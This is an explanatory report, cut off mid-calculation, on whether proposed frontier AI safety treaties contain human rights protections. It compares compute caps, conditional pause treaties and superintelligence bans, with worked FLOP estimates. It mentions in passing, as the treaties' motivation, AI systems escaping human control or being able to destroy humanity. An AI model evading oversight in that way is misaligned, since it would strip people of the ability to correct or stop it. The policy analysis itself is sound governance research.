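# Human rights content in proposed frontier AI safety treaties

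## What are frontier AI treaty drafts, and what counts as human rights content?

Frontier AI treaty drafts are proposed international agreements to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Campaign groups, research institutes and academics have published them since 2023. Most would restrict how developers train large models, and some would forbid artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The drafts respond mainly to fears of catastrophe, such as a system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon.

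Human rights bodies took up AI earlier and for other reasons. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN's discussion began in 2013, when a special rapporteur to the Human Rights Council raised the prospect of weapons that pick their own targets. The Council later took up privacy, surveillance and bias, adopting resolutions from 2019 onward. Many developing countries wanted to talk about access and growth instead. Dwan says agreement that safety needs discussion is recent, and some governments at first suspected that "safety" was a pretext for keeping the technology from them.

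So the two agendas developed largely separately, and nothing required safety treaties to include the older one. A draft may ban uses of AI such as social scoring and mass surveillance. If it doesn't, it matters whether it gives a reason.

### Treaty texts, policy papers and public calls

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Private people cannot conclude one, but they can draft one and hope that a government takes it up. In 1997, for example, Costa Rica sent the UN a model convention on nuclear weapons that a group of lawyers, scientists and physicians had drafted. A non-state draft has no official standing until a government takes it up, and even then it binds nobody. Officials can still use it to see which questions an agreement would have to settle.

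A full treaty text has numbered articles in the form that states would sign, so a reader can check the exact wording of each duty and confirm whether anything is missing.

A policy paper recommends terms for a treaty without writing them all out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and then recommends a conditional treaty, under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

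A public call demands a treaty or a ban but leaves its content, such as what an inspector may search, to governments. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence before another warning shot arrives. Miotti also co-wrote a treaty proposal in 2023.

Villalobos and Maas found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new international AI institutions omit any detailed analysis of treaty design, and that proposals for new treaties often neglect it too.

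### Whether any state has tabled a text

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no report of a state formally proposing the text of a frontier AI treaty. But AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's autumn debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

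Singapore came closest to proposing a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the Assembly on 26 September to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) mentions no draft of it in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. In the same speech, Balakrishnan said it was too late to call for a halt. A month later, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wanted to begin with a small pilot for reporting AI incidents rather than "an elaborate new international architecture" (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

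In September, Finland and Norway led a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The declaration is a public call, though governments issued it. At the Bridgetown summit, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General promoted a common framework for managing AI risk. His technology envoy had said of it beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The hosts closed the summit with a political appeal and no agreement, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

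A committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian text on AI by 79 votes to 57, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), but it is a non-binding resolution and deals with monopoly and developing countries' access. Britain wants a compact among the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had set out principles for it by the end of November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

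States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, but that is a separate subject from frontier models. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that those talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The founding agreement of such a body could in principle contain duties for frontier developers, so the finding here is only that none were found, not that none exist.

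### The parts of a treaty

Treaties open with a preamble, in which the parties give their reasons. Lawyers use it to interpret the articles, but it ordinarily creates no duty of its own. Definitions come next, and they determine which systems the treaty covers. If a draft defines a covered system by its size, for example, a small face-matching program falls outside every article that follows.

The obligations set out what states must do or prevent. Each government must then make its own companies comply, usually by passing a law. The verification provisions set out how parties check on one another, through measures such as reports, inspections and the monitoring of computer chips. These provisions also affect individuals most directly, since an inspector in a data centre may question staff or come across their messages.

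A savings clause in a treaty leaves states free to adopt further rules of their own. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has one, which preserves the right of any group of states to keep its region free of nuclear weapons.

Some drafters choose a looser structure, the framework convention, which sets general aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. The UN adopted its climate convention in 1992, for example, and binding emission targets followed five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope and firm obligations from the start wherever states already agree, because framework conventions without such obligations have often achieved little. If a framework convention lacks a ban that would protect human rights, its drafters may simply have expected a protocol to deal with it.

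### Training computation as a proxy for danger

Most drafts decide which systems to restrict by counting the computation that went into training them. During training a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, again and again until the output improves. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. One such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common approximation for language models is

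C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a treaty's duties or prohibitions apply. A threshold above which training is forbidden outright is called a compute cap. The lowest thresholds in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about three hundred times the compute at the bottom of that range. Domestic rules have started at or above the top of it. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶.

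Training computation serves as a proxy for danger because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and a more capable model can do more damage. The proxy is also practical, because danger is hard to measure before a model exists, whereas large-scale computing needs physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, and governments can find, count and withhold those chips.

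Both steps are open to doubt. Scaling laws are observed patterns and could fail. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. One 2023 proposal would have the parties meet at least yearly in Geneva to revise it, and other researchers want revisions every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training run or while the model is in use. The alternatives are also difficult to apply, because there is no standard measure of training data quality and capabilities are hard to predict in advance. Scholefield and colleagues accept the threshold as an "initial filter", to be followed by audits.

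Compute thresholds are of limited use for protecting human rights because they measure the size of a training run, not how people use the resulting model. A ministry can rank citizens with a statistical model that runs on an ordinary office computer and falls far below every threshold in these proposals.

### Use bans

A use ban forbids a particular use of AI on human rights grounds, whatever the size of the model. The best-known list of such bans is in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024.

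The Act forbids social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. It also forbids untargeted face-image scraping, which means collecting pictures of faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. Finally, it forbids manipulative systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

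The conditions in these rules matter as much as the names of the practices they ban. A government can rate people and still comply with the social scoring ban if the consequences are proportionate and related to the setting the data came from. The reach of a pledge to "ban social scoring" in a treaty draft likewise depends on the conditions attached to it, if any.

A clause counts as a use ban here only if it forbids a use of AI on human rights grounds. A clause against using AI to design a pathogen doesn't count, because its purpose is to prevent mass casualties and it could appear in a draft that doesn't address privacy or discrimination. If such clauses counted, nearly every safety treaty would look like a rights treaty.

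### How to read a draft for rights content

Rights content can appear in five places. The sample wording in the table is invented.

| Place | What it contains | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | A rule against a named use, whatever the size of the model | "No Party shall permit social scoring by public authorities." |
| General rights duty | A duty to respect rights, with no named use | "Parties shall apply this Treaty consistently with human rights." |
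| Enforcement safeguard | Protection from the treaty's own monitoring, inspections and penalties | "Inspectors shall not copy personal data." |
| Savings clause | Freedom for states to adopt further rules | "Nothing in this Treaty prevents stricter national rules." |
| Preamble | Rights among the reasons for the treaty | "Recalling the Universal Declaration of Human Rights," |

These provisions differ considerably in the protection they give individuals. Under a use ban that covers social scoring, a citizen who has been scored can point to a specific breach. A general rights duty is vaguer and often repeats states' existing obligations under human rights treaties, but it also covers uses that no drafter foresaw. An enforcement safeguard protects an engineer whose laboratory is inspected, but not the citizen who was scored. A savings clause allows a government to ban social scoring without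 requiring it to, so a government that favors the practice can sign the treaty and continue it.

If a draft has no use ban, the next thing to look for is a statement from its authors. Where they state that they left such matters out, the case is a deliberate exclusion. Where they give no such statement, it is an omission. The statement may stand in the draft, in a commentary on it or in another publication by the same people. Take this invented clause:

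> Article 4. No Party shall permit the training of an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors who verify this duty shall not copy personal data. Nothing in this Article prevents a Party from adopting stricter rules on AI.

Article 4 opens with a compute cap, which has no rights content, followed by an enforcement safeguard and a savings clause. It contains no use ban, and if the authors published nothing else, this is an omission. If they added a note saying, "We leave surveillance and social scoring to other agreements, because few states would accept everything in one text," the missing ban would be a deliberate exclusion, even though the text of Article 4 had not changed. Others could then examine and dispute the reason for it.

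A note that reads "This treaty addresses the loss of human control over AI" is harder to classify. One could fairly argue that it excludes everything else, but on a stricter reading this is still an omission, because the reader has to infer what is left out. Even an express exclusion counts only for the subjects it covers. Scholefield and colleagues put "systemic risks" outside the scope of their paper, with labour markets, the environment and global inequality as examples, and explain that the proposals they review do not directly apply to them. Those risks are deliberately excluded, but surveillance and social scoring are not among the examples, so the passage does not establish whether use bans are deliberately excluded too.

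A strict reading is needed because a draft's silence on human rights is compatible with almost any motive. Its drafters may believe that existing human rights law already covers the problem, or that a longer treaty would never pass. They may oppose use bans outright, or they may simply not have thought about the issue. The habit that Villalobos and Maas describe could also explain the silence, since a paper that never reaches questions of treaty design will have no savings clause or preamble for rights to appear in. Silence in a full treaty text is therefore somewhat more informative than silence in a short policy paper, though neither establishes a reason. A mention of human rights also calls for caution, because a drafter can copy such a line into a preamble out of habit.

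### Which documents the survey covers

The survey covers treaty proposals that non-state authors have published since 2023. Each would limit the most capable AI systems and has terms specific enough to compare. The survey uses public calls only as background, and compares the proposals with the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which states negotiated.

Two reviews are the starting points. Scholefield and colleagues list eleven proposals from 2023 and 2024, several of which concern institutions or voluntary pauses more than treaties. Villalobos and Maas cover a wider range, including autonomous weapons, moratoria on particular systems and a suggested "Universal Convention" to uphold dignity, privacy and freedom, which is based on human values rather than the risk of catastrophe. Drafts that appeared after these reviews need separate searches.

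No survey of these drafts can be complete. Campaign groups revise their web pages, sometimes without marking the change, and some drafts presumably circulate only among officials. The larger gap is probably drafts in other languages. All eleven proposals on Scholefield and colleagues' list are in English, and a search that starts there could easily miss a draft by a Chinese or Russian scholar. Counts of how many drafts contain a use ban therefore describe the known English-language proposals and can't be used to estimate what treaty drafters everywhere think about rights.

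## What do the compute-cap and conditional treaty drafts say about rights?

The compute-cap and conditional treaty drafts contain very few clauses that protect human rights. Any protection has to come from separate clauses, because neither a compute cap nor a conditional treaty depends on how anyone uses the finished model. One treaty text mentions fundamental rights as the last item in a list of examples.

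### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence

That text is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Miotti (2023) offered to governments as a template in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Akash Wasil drafted it with him, and Scholefield and colleagues credit both men, although the paper's second version lists only Miotti as author. The treaty has fourteen articles and borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

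Article II(1) requires each state to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The prohibition covers both military and civilian systems, and it extends beyond training, so a ministry that already had a model above the cap would have to give it up. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the starting cap.

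The cap would protect some rights as a side effect. For example, a security service could not use a forbidden model to read millions of private messages. Unlike a use ban, the cap applies regardless of purpose, so a hospital could not use the model either.

Article II(4) also prohibits human-level AI, artificial superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, regardless of how much computation went into them. If a government argued that a small surveillance system was highly dangerous, the other parties would probably reject the argument, because the treaty defines dangerous systems by their severe risks to global or national security and the preamble is mostly about catastrophe.

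The mention of rights is in Article II(2), which covers systems between a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the cap. States must regulate these systems, and anyone who develops or uses one must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". These include information security requirements, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and "other regulations protecting safety and fundamental rights".

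A state would therefore have to adopt some rules and make developers and users demonstrate that they comply, but it would not have to adopt any particular rule on the list. A government could require audits and information security, write nothing about privacy or discrimination, and reasonably claim that it had met its obligation. Article I doesn't define fundamental rights, so the parties could disagree about whether the phrase means the rights in UN treaties, the European Union's charter or each state's constitution.

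On a more generous reading, a state whose rules ignored rights altogether would have some trouble calling those rules "appropriate", because lawyers use examples to interpret a vague word. The word "other" supports this reading a little, since it implies that audits and risk assessments are also meant to protect rights. Even so, the clause is weaker than a general rights duty. In the summary that precedes the treaty, Miotti describes the regulated band without mentioning rights.

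The most useful word in Article II(2) may be "using". A police force that ran a language model of GPT-3's size would count as a user, so it would have to show that it followed the rules, although the government that runs the police also writes those rules.

Article XI, the savings clause, preserves the right of any state or group of states to regulate AI by criteria other than FLOP, such as "the domains in which the artificial intelligence can be applied". It also preserves national rules on systems below the thresholds, and extra rules inside the regulated band as long as they don't interfere with the treaty's obligations. The European Union could therefore keep its ban on social scoring, but it could not use the treaty to complain about a party that allowed the practice.

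The last paragraph of Article XI makes each state responsible for regulating developers whose activities could threaten national or global security. Governments have often justified surveillance on national security grounds, so this duty gives individuals little reassurance about their rights.

The treaty leaves out social scoring because its regulated band begins at 10²¹ FLOP. Its definition of AI easily covers a program that rates citizens, since it includes any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions.

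The preamble also does not mention human rights, which is odd because it quotes from a sentence in the UN Charter that does. The drafters reaffirm the UN's commitment to cooperate on "international problems of an economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character", a phrase from Article 1, but leave out the part that follows about promoting respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. They may simply have wanted a shorter line, but they could have included that part without creating any duty. The preamble does support privacy-preserving ways of monitoring hardware, and Article VIII protects whistleblowers, but both provisions concern the treaty's own enforcement.

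Two further provisions affect how widely the mention of rights could apply. Under Article VI, the parties would negotiate to create an international agency, which could adjust both thresholds. The drafters expect dangerous systems to require less and less computation. If the agency lowered the Danger Threshold in response, Article II(2) would apply to smaller systems without being reworded. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would not have to consider what governments might do with such systems.

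The drafters explain why they want a compute cap and why its thresholds are imperfect, but they don't say in the paper that they left surveillance or social scoring to other agreements. Judged by their stated reasons, the lack of a ban on such uses is an omission.

### Bilge's treaty and its joint laboratory

Miotti and Wasil took some of their principles from an earlier 2023 draft, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. As Scholefield and colleagues describe Bilge's draft, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP. No one could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also research alignment, or how to make an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. The treaty would also set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

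A state that joined would have to stop its own companies and agencies from training models in the range reserved for the laboratory. That would prevent any single security service from training the largest models. Whether states could use the laboratory's models for surveillance would depend on its terms of access, which the description does not cover.

Scholefield and colleagues' description of Bilge's treaty also doesn't mention any clause on rights. But they were comparing thresholds and institutions, and had no particular reason to record such a clause if they found one, so their description doesn't show whether the treaty addresses rights.

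The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes a treaty with similar core components: compute thresholds that fall over time, a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, a commission to monitor compliance, and access for countries to safe models through APIs (interfaces that let one program use another). None of the four is a rule about rights, though a short list in a public call is a poor guide to what a full treaty would contain.

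Bilge and Miotti later published *A Narrow Path* (2024) with two other authors. It is a broader plan, not a revision of either treaty.

### PauseAI's proposal and its exception for narrow AI

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, lists its proposed treaty measures on a web page but does not draft them as articles. In the version of 9 October 2024, the group wants all UN member states to sign the treaty. An international agency would decide whether to approve deployments of AI models and new training runs above a certain size, which the group suggests setting at one billion parameters. States would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety.

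A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three criteria: it has more than 10¹² parameters, its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The capability criterion could cover a model far below the other two limits. But PauseAI adds that the measure does not target narrow AI systems, "like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer".

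The exception depends on the kind of system, not its purpose. A campaign group would understandably want to reassure doctors, but if software that finds tumours in scans is exempt because it is narrow image recognition, so is software that finds protesters in a crowd.

PauseAI states that it leaves narrow systems alone, but it does not mention surveillance or social scoring. Readers have to infer that the exception covers these uses, so on a strict reading PauseAI does not deliberately exclude use bans. The page has no other kind of rights clause.

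PauseAI's proposal comes closest to a rights provision when it demands "strong democratic control" over any superintelligence that people might one day know how to build safely. PauseAI thinks such a system would be too powerful for a single company or country. The demand concerns who governs the technology, and a majority could still use a democratically controlled system to watch a minority.

PauseAI also lists measures that would slow AI development indirectly. A ban on training on copyrighted material would protect authors and, PauseAI argues, slow the growth of inequality. Another measure would make a model's creators liable for crimes that people commit with the model. This liability might deter some abuses, but it would not cover a government's own surveillance where the law authorizes it.

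One of PauseAI's long-term suggestions would restrict freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to publish research. PauseAI fears that better algorithms will eventually let people train a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps on a home computer, so it wants governments to consider limits on publishing such algorithms. It compares the means of enforcement to those for illegal pornography. States that restrict freedom of expression normally have to show that the restriction is lawful and necessary. The proposal includes no such test, no appeal and no exception for academic work.

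According to an unofficial copy of the page, a later version dates from 4 February 2025. In it, PauseAI (2025) uses a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, instead of a comparison with GPT-4, and keeps the two size limits. The group also wants a faster treaty-making process that involves both the United States and China and that no single country can veto. The new version keeps the exception for narrow AI and adds no protection for rights.

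### How the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, noted that many people found an immediate global pause politically unpalatable. In a 2024 article in Time, it proposed that states agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", in which a government or developer promises to act if AI shows a dangerous capability that it has specified in advance.

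Government AI safety institutes would judge when AI is too close to a loss of human control. Developers could still build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. AI for a single task, such as finding new medicines, would be unaffected.

In their 2025 paper, Scholefield and colleagues turn the proposal into a procedure:

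1. The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. They may add other measures to it. The paper recommends no number and allows no exemption for an international laboratory.
2. Public bodies audit each model above the threshold while its developer is still building it. They have access to some or all of its inner workings, and they test it for dangerous behaviour.
3. Accredited private auditors examine the developer's information security and its management of risk.
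4. The developer has to satisfy the institutes that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The institutes may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.
5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states must ensure that development pauses.

The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but in the detailed recommendations the institutes make the finding and the states carry out the pause. The treaty would ideally cover public and military models too, so a government might have to halt one of its own projects.

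The paper proposes broader grounds for a pause than the article did. The article was concerned with loss of control, whereas the paper would also let the institutes act on other malfunctions and on malicious use. Otto Barten, who co-wrote the paper, treats loss of control as one risk among several in his announcement, *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*.

The paper lists fake content, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as malicious uses, and unreliability, bias and loss of human control as malfunctions. It excludes systemic risks, such as those to the labour market, from its scope.

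### Whether bias could trigger a pause

Bias is the only item on that list directly connected to human rights, because a biased system can discriminate. Suppose welfare offices plan to assess claims with a model above the threshold, and the audit shows that it rejects valid claims from one ethnic group far more often than from others. The recommendations would not prevent an institute from calling this a malfunction, finding the risk unacceptable and triggering the pause.

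Nothing in the paper requires a pause over bias either. The paper does not define an unacceptable level of bias, and the only figure the Observatory suggested, 0.002% a year, was for loss of control. The introduction lists bias as a risk, but the recommendations do not name it, presumably including it among the "other malfunction risks". A pause is also an awkward remedy for bias, because it stops work on the model but gives no hearing or compensation to a family that has already lost its benefits.

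Correcting the bias would not address surveillance and could make it worse. A face recognition system that misidentifies people from one ethnic group is unjust to them. Once its developers fix the fault, it can track everyone accurately, and there is no longer a malfunction to report.

The paper's examples of malicious use are things that a government would want to prevent, so the category does not easily cover a government's own surveillance. To apply it, the government's own institute would have to call the government's conduct malicious. The Observatory argued for the institutes in Time on the grounds that, as public bodies, they are independent of the mostly private AI companies, but that does not make them independent of the state.

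Other countries' institutes could provide only a limited check. Scholefield and colleagues report that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The other parties would then have to accept its results. This might work for bioweapons, where governments share an interest in honest results, but it is much less promising for domestic surveillance.

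The paper contains little about rights or privacy. The word "rights" appears only in the title of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and "privacy" does not appear at all. "Surveillance" appears once, for the methods that authorities could use to find data centres and oversee the companies that run them. The recommendations don't protect rights under another name either, except for whatever protection an institute's work on bias might provide.

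One could argue that the paper deliberately excludes privacy by reference. Its footnote on the exclusion of systemic risks cites the pages on that subject in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which include a section on privacy. But the paper does not name privacy among its examples, and the footnote has no bearing on social scoring. The absence of use bans as a group is therefore still closer to an omission than to a deliberate exclusion.

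### A city-wide face recognition model

A city that wanted to track its residents through the streets would need a model that turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, nearly the same for any two photographs of one person. A developer would train the model once, on faces from anywhere. The city would then store a list for each resident and compare it with the lists for faces on its cameras. Adding a million residents would take more storage but no more training.

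The computation for training such a model is approximately

operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of passes

The factor of 3 is there because the computer first runs each image through the model and then works backwards to correct the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as the first step. Suppose one image needs 25 billion operations, and the developer goes through 40 million photographs 20 times. These are round assumptions for a large system, not measurements of a real one. They give

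25 × 10⁹ × 3 × 40 × 10⁶ × 20 = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so it would finish the job in about two days.

The lowest threshold in these treaties, 10²¹ FLOP, is about 17 times higher. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its draft agreement, the agreement requires monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP and forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also forbids post-training, the additional training that adapts an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. It covers computing clusters only if they have at least the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

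The result would change only if the assumptions were badly wrong. If the developer used ten times as many photographs and a model needing ten times as many operations per image, the total would be 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would put the system inside Miotti and Wasil's regulated band, where its users would have to follow whatever rules their government thought appropriate. The total would still be below MIRI's monitoring threshold and less than a hundredth of either draft's cap.

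Miotti and Wasil set their thresholds by the computation required to develop a system, so their treaty would not count the computation that the city uses afterwards. If it did, and 10,000 cameras each submitted one face a second, the recognition step would take 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The running total would pass 10²¹ operations in about 46 days but would take well over a century to reach 10²⁴.

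The other tests in these proposals don't cover the face recognition system either. PauseAI does not target narrow AI of this kind. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no fixed threshold, but it focuses on general-purpose AI, so an institute would have no obvious reason to audit a face recognition model. The treaty's attention to bias would not change this, although bias in face recognition is well known. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

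A defender of compute thresholds could reply that surveillance is no longer limited to matching faces. Security services can now use a large language model to read private messages, summarize a person's opinions and pick out people for closer attention. This requires a general system, and a compute cap would make the most capable ones unlawful. A strict cap might do more against this kind of surveillance than a use ban that a government ignores, because other states can count its chips more easily than they can check what software its police run. But smaller language models would stay legal, and they get better at the same work as algorithms improve. A conditional treaty would offer less protection, since governments could also use large models that passed their audits for surveillance.

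### A very large model for medicine

A company might train a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of medical text, scans and genetic data, and sell it only to hospitals and drug researchers. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, training would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50,000 times as much as the face recognition model needed.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Face recognition model, 6 × 10¹⁹ | Medical model, 3 × 10²⁴ |
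|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil: regulation | 10²¹ | Not covered | Covered |
| MIRI: monitoring | 10²² | Not covered | Covered |
| Bilge: joint laboratory only | 10²³ | Not covered | Covered |
| Miotti and Wasil: prohibition | 10²⁴ | Not covered | Forbidden |
| MIRI: prohibition | 10²⁴ | Not covered | Forbidden unless the agency grants an exception |
| PauseAI: safety guarantee | 10²⁵ | Not covered | Below the size limits |
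| Bilge: prohibition | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Below the limit |
| Conditional treaty: audits | The institutes would decide | Almost certainly not covered | Unclear |

Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, nobody could develop, own or use the medical model. The treaty has no medical exception, and its savings clause lets states add rules but not relax the cap. The company would have to wait until the international agency changed the threshold or lifted the moratorium. Under Bilge's treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the joint laboratory could train the model but the company could not.

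PauseAI would probably regard the medical model as narrow. The size limits would not apply to it, but PauseAI's proposed agency might still have to approve the training run, because the model's 50 billion parameters far exceed the suggested one billion. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is harder to apply because the Time article exempts AI for single tasks such as finding medicines, while the paper's recommendations cover "models above the threshold" without that exemption. If the institutes treated the model as general-purpose AI and set the threshold low enough, they would audit it and let the company continue unless they found an unacceptable risk.

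A drafter who wants to prevent mass casualties has reasons to look closely at a model sold "only for medicine", so the cap's result is not simply a mistake. The restriction is the company's sales policy, and the model itself might well answer questions on other subjects. Knowledge that helps a researcher design a vaccine can also help somebody design a pathogen, and a thief who copied the model would not be bound by the company's contracts.

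Still, the delay works against two rights recognized in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the right to health and the right to benefit from scientific progress. If the model would have found a treatment, patients go without it during the delay. Miotti and Wasil's Article VII commits states to share the benefits of safe AI, but that doesn't help patients while the model is forbidden.

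Even a strict draft can exempt particular uses. Under *Article IV* of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, an international agency's Executive Council could exempt specific activities by a two-thirds vote. The article names medical technology and self-driving vehicles, provided that the agency's head considers the activity safe, and an exemption could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty based on compute thresholds can therefore distinguish between uses, though Article IV does so only to permit a use.

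## What do the drafts that would ban superintelligence say about rights?

None of the drafts that would ban superintelligence prohibits any use of AI on human rights grounds. The most detailed draft permits and encourages "application-specific" AI, in wording broad enough to include surveillance software. It also raises concerns about misuse and concentrated power, but leaves both for leaders to consider when deciding whether to lift the ban.

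*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, California, published the draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join them.

### Extinction as the only stated danger

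MIRI summarizes the preamble's main purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. The parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". They recall earlier arms control and nonproliferation agreements, but no human rights treaty. The final clause says they also want to preserve access to the benefits of AI. This comes close to the right to benefit from scientific progress, but the preamble presents access as a goal of states, not something they owe to anyone.

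Under Article I, the parties may not develop or deploy superintelligence. They must also prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so, and may not allow activities that "materially advance toward ASI".

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of somebody creating such a system. A government project to monitor every citizen for life would therefore count as dangerous only if it substantially increased that risk.

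In their commentary on Article I, Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for stopping a technology early. The protocol forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It resembles a use ban in form, and its purpose is to spare people suffering. Scher and colleagues want something stricter, because the protocol does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. That worry is sensible for superintelligence but matters much less for social scoring, where the harm comes from using the system on people.

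### What the text contains on rights and surveillance

The words that a reader would look for are mostly missing.

| Term | In the preamble and articles | In the rest of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| "Human rights" | Absent | Absent |
| "Civil liberties" | Absent | Absent |
| "Surveillance" or "surveil" | Once, for watching a suspected site before an inspection | As a danger of AI, as something the US government already does, and as a way to check compliance |
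| "Privacy" | Once, for reports on restricted research | In commentary on inspecting data centres and checking on researchers |

Only one passage describes surveillance as a harm AI could cause. Scher and colleagues write in their overview of risks that AI used for "mass surveillance, propaganda, and police-state oppression" may allow extreme concentrations of power. None of the agreement's articles addresses this risk. Articles IX and X protect whistleblowers and confidential information, but only in connection with the agreement's enforcement.

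On a strict reading, the lack of a ban on any government uses of AI is an omission, because Scher and colleagues never state that they left such bans out. Article VIII says that the agreement "restricts only" research that would advance superintelligence or undermine verification, but that sentence does not address how governments use AI. A failure to think of surveillance does not explain the omission.

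### Surveillance within the training limits

Article IV prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day.

These limits restrict training but not the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues want to preserve current applications, and they doubt that states could withdraw the largest models anyway. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and that many of these were already free to download. Miotti and Wasil's treaty, by contrast, would make states give up any model above its cap.

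A security service could therefore take a downloadable language model and adapt it. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, and the service trains it further on a billion tokens of intercepted messages until it reliably picks out critics of the government. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, this takes

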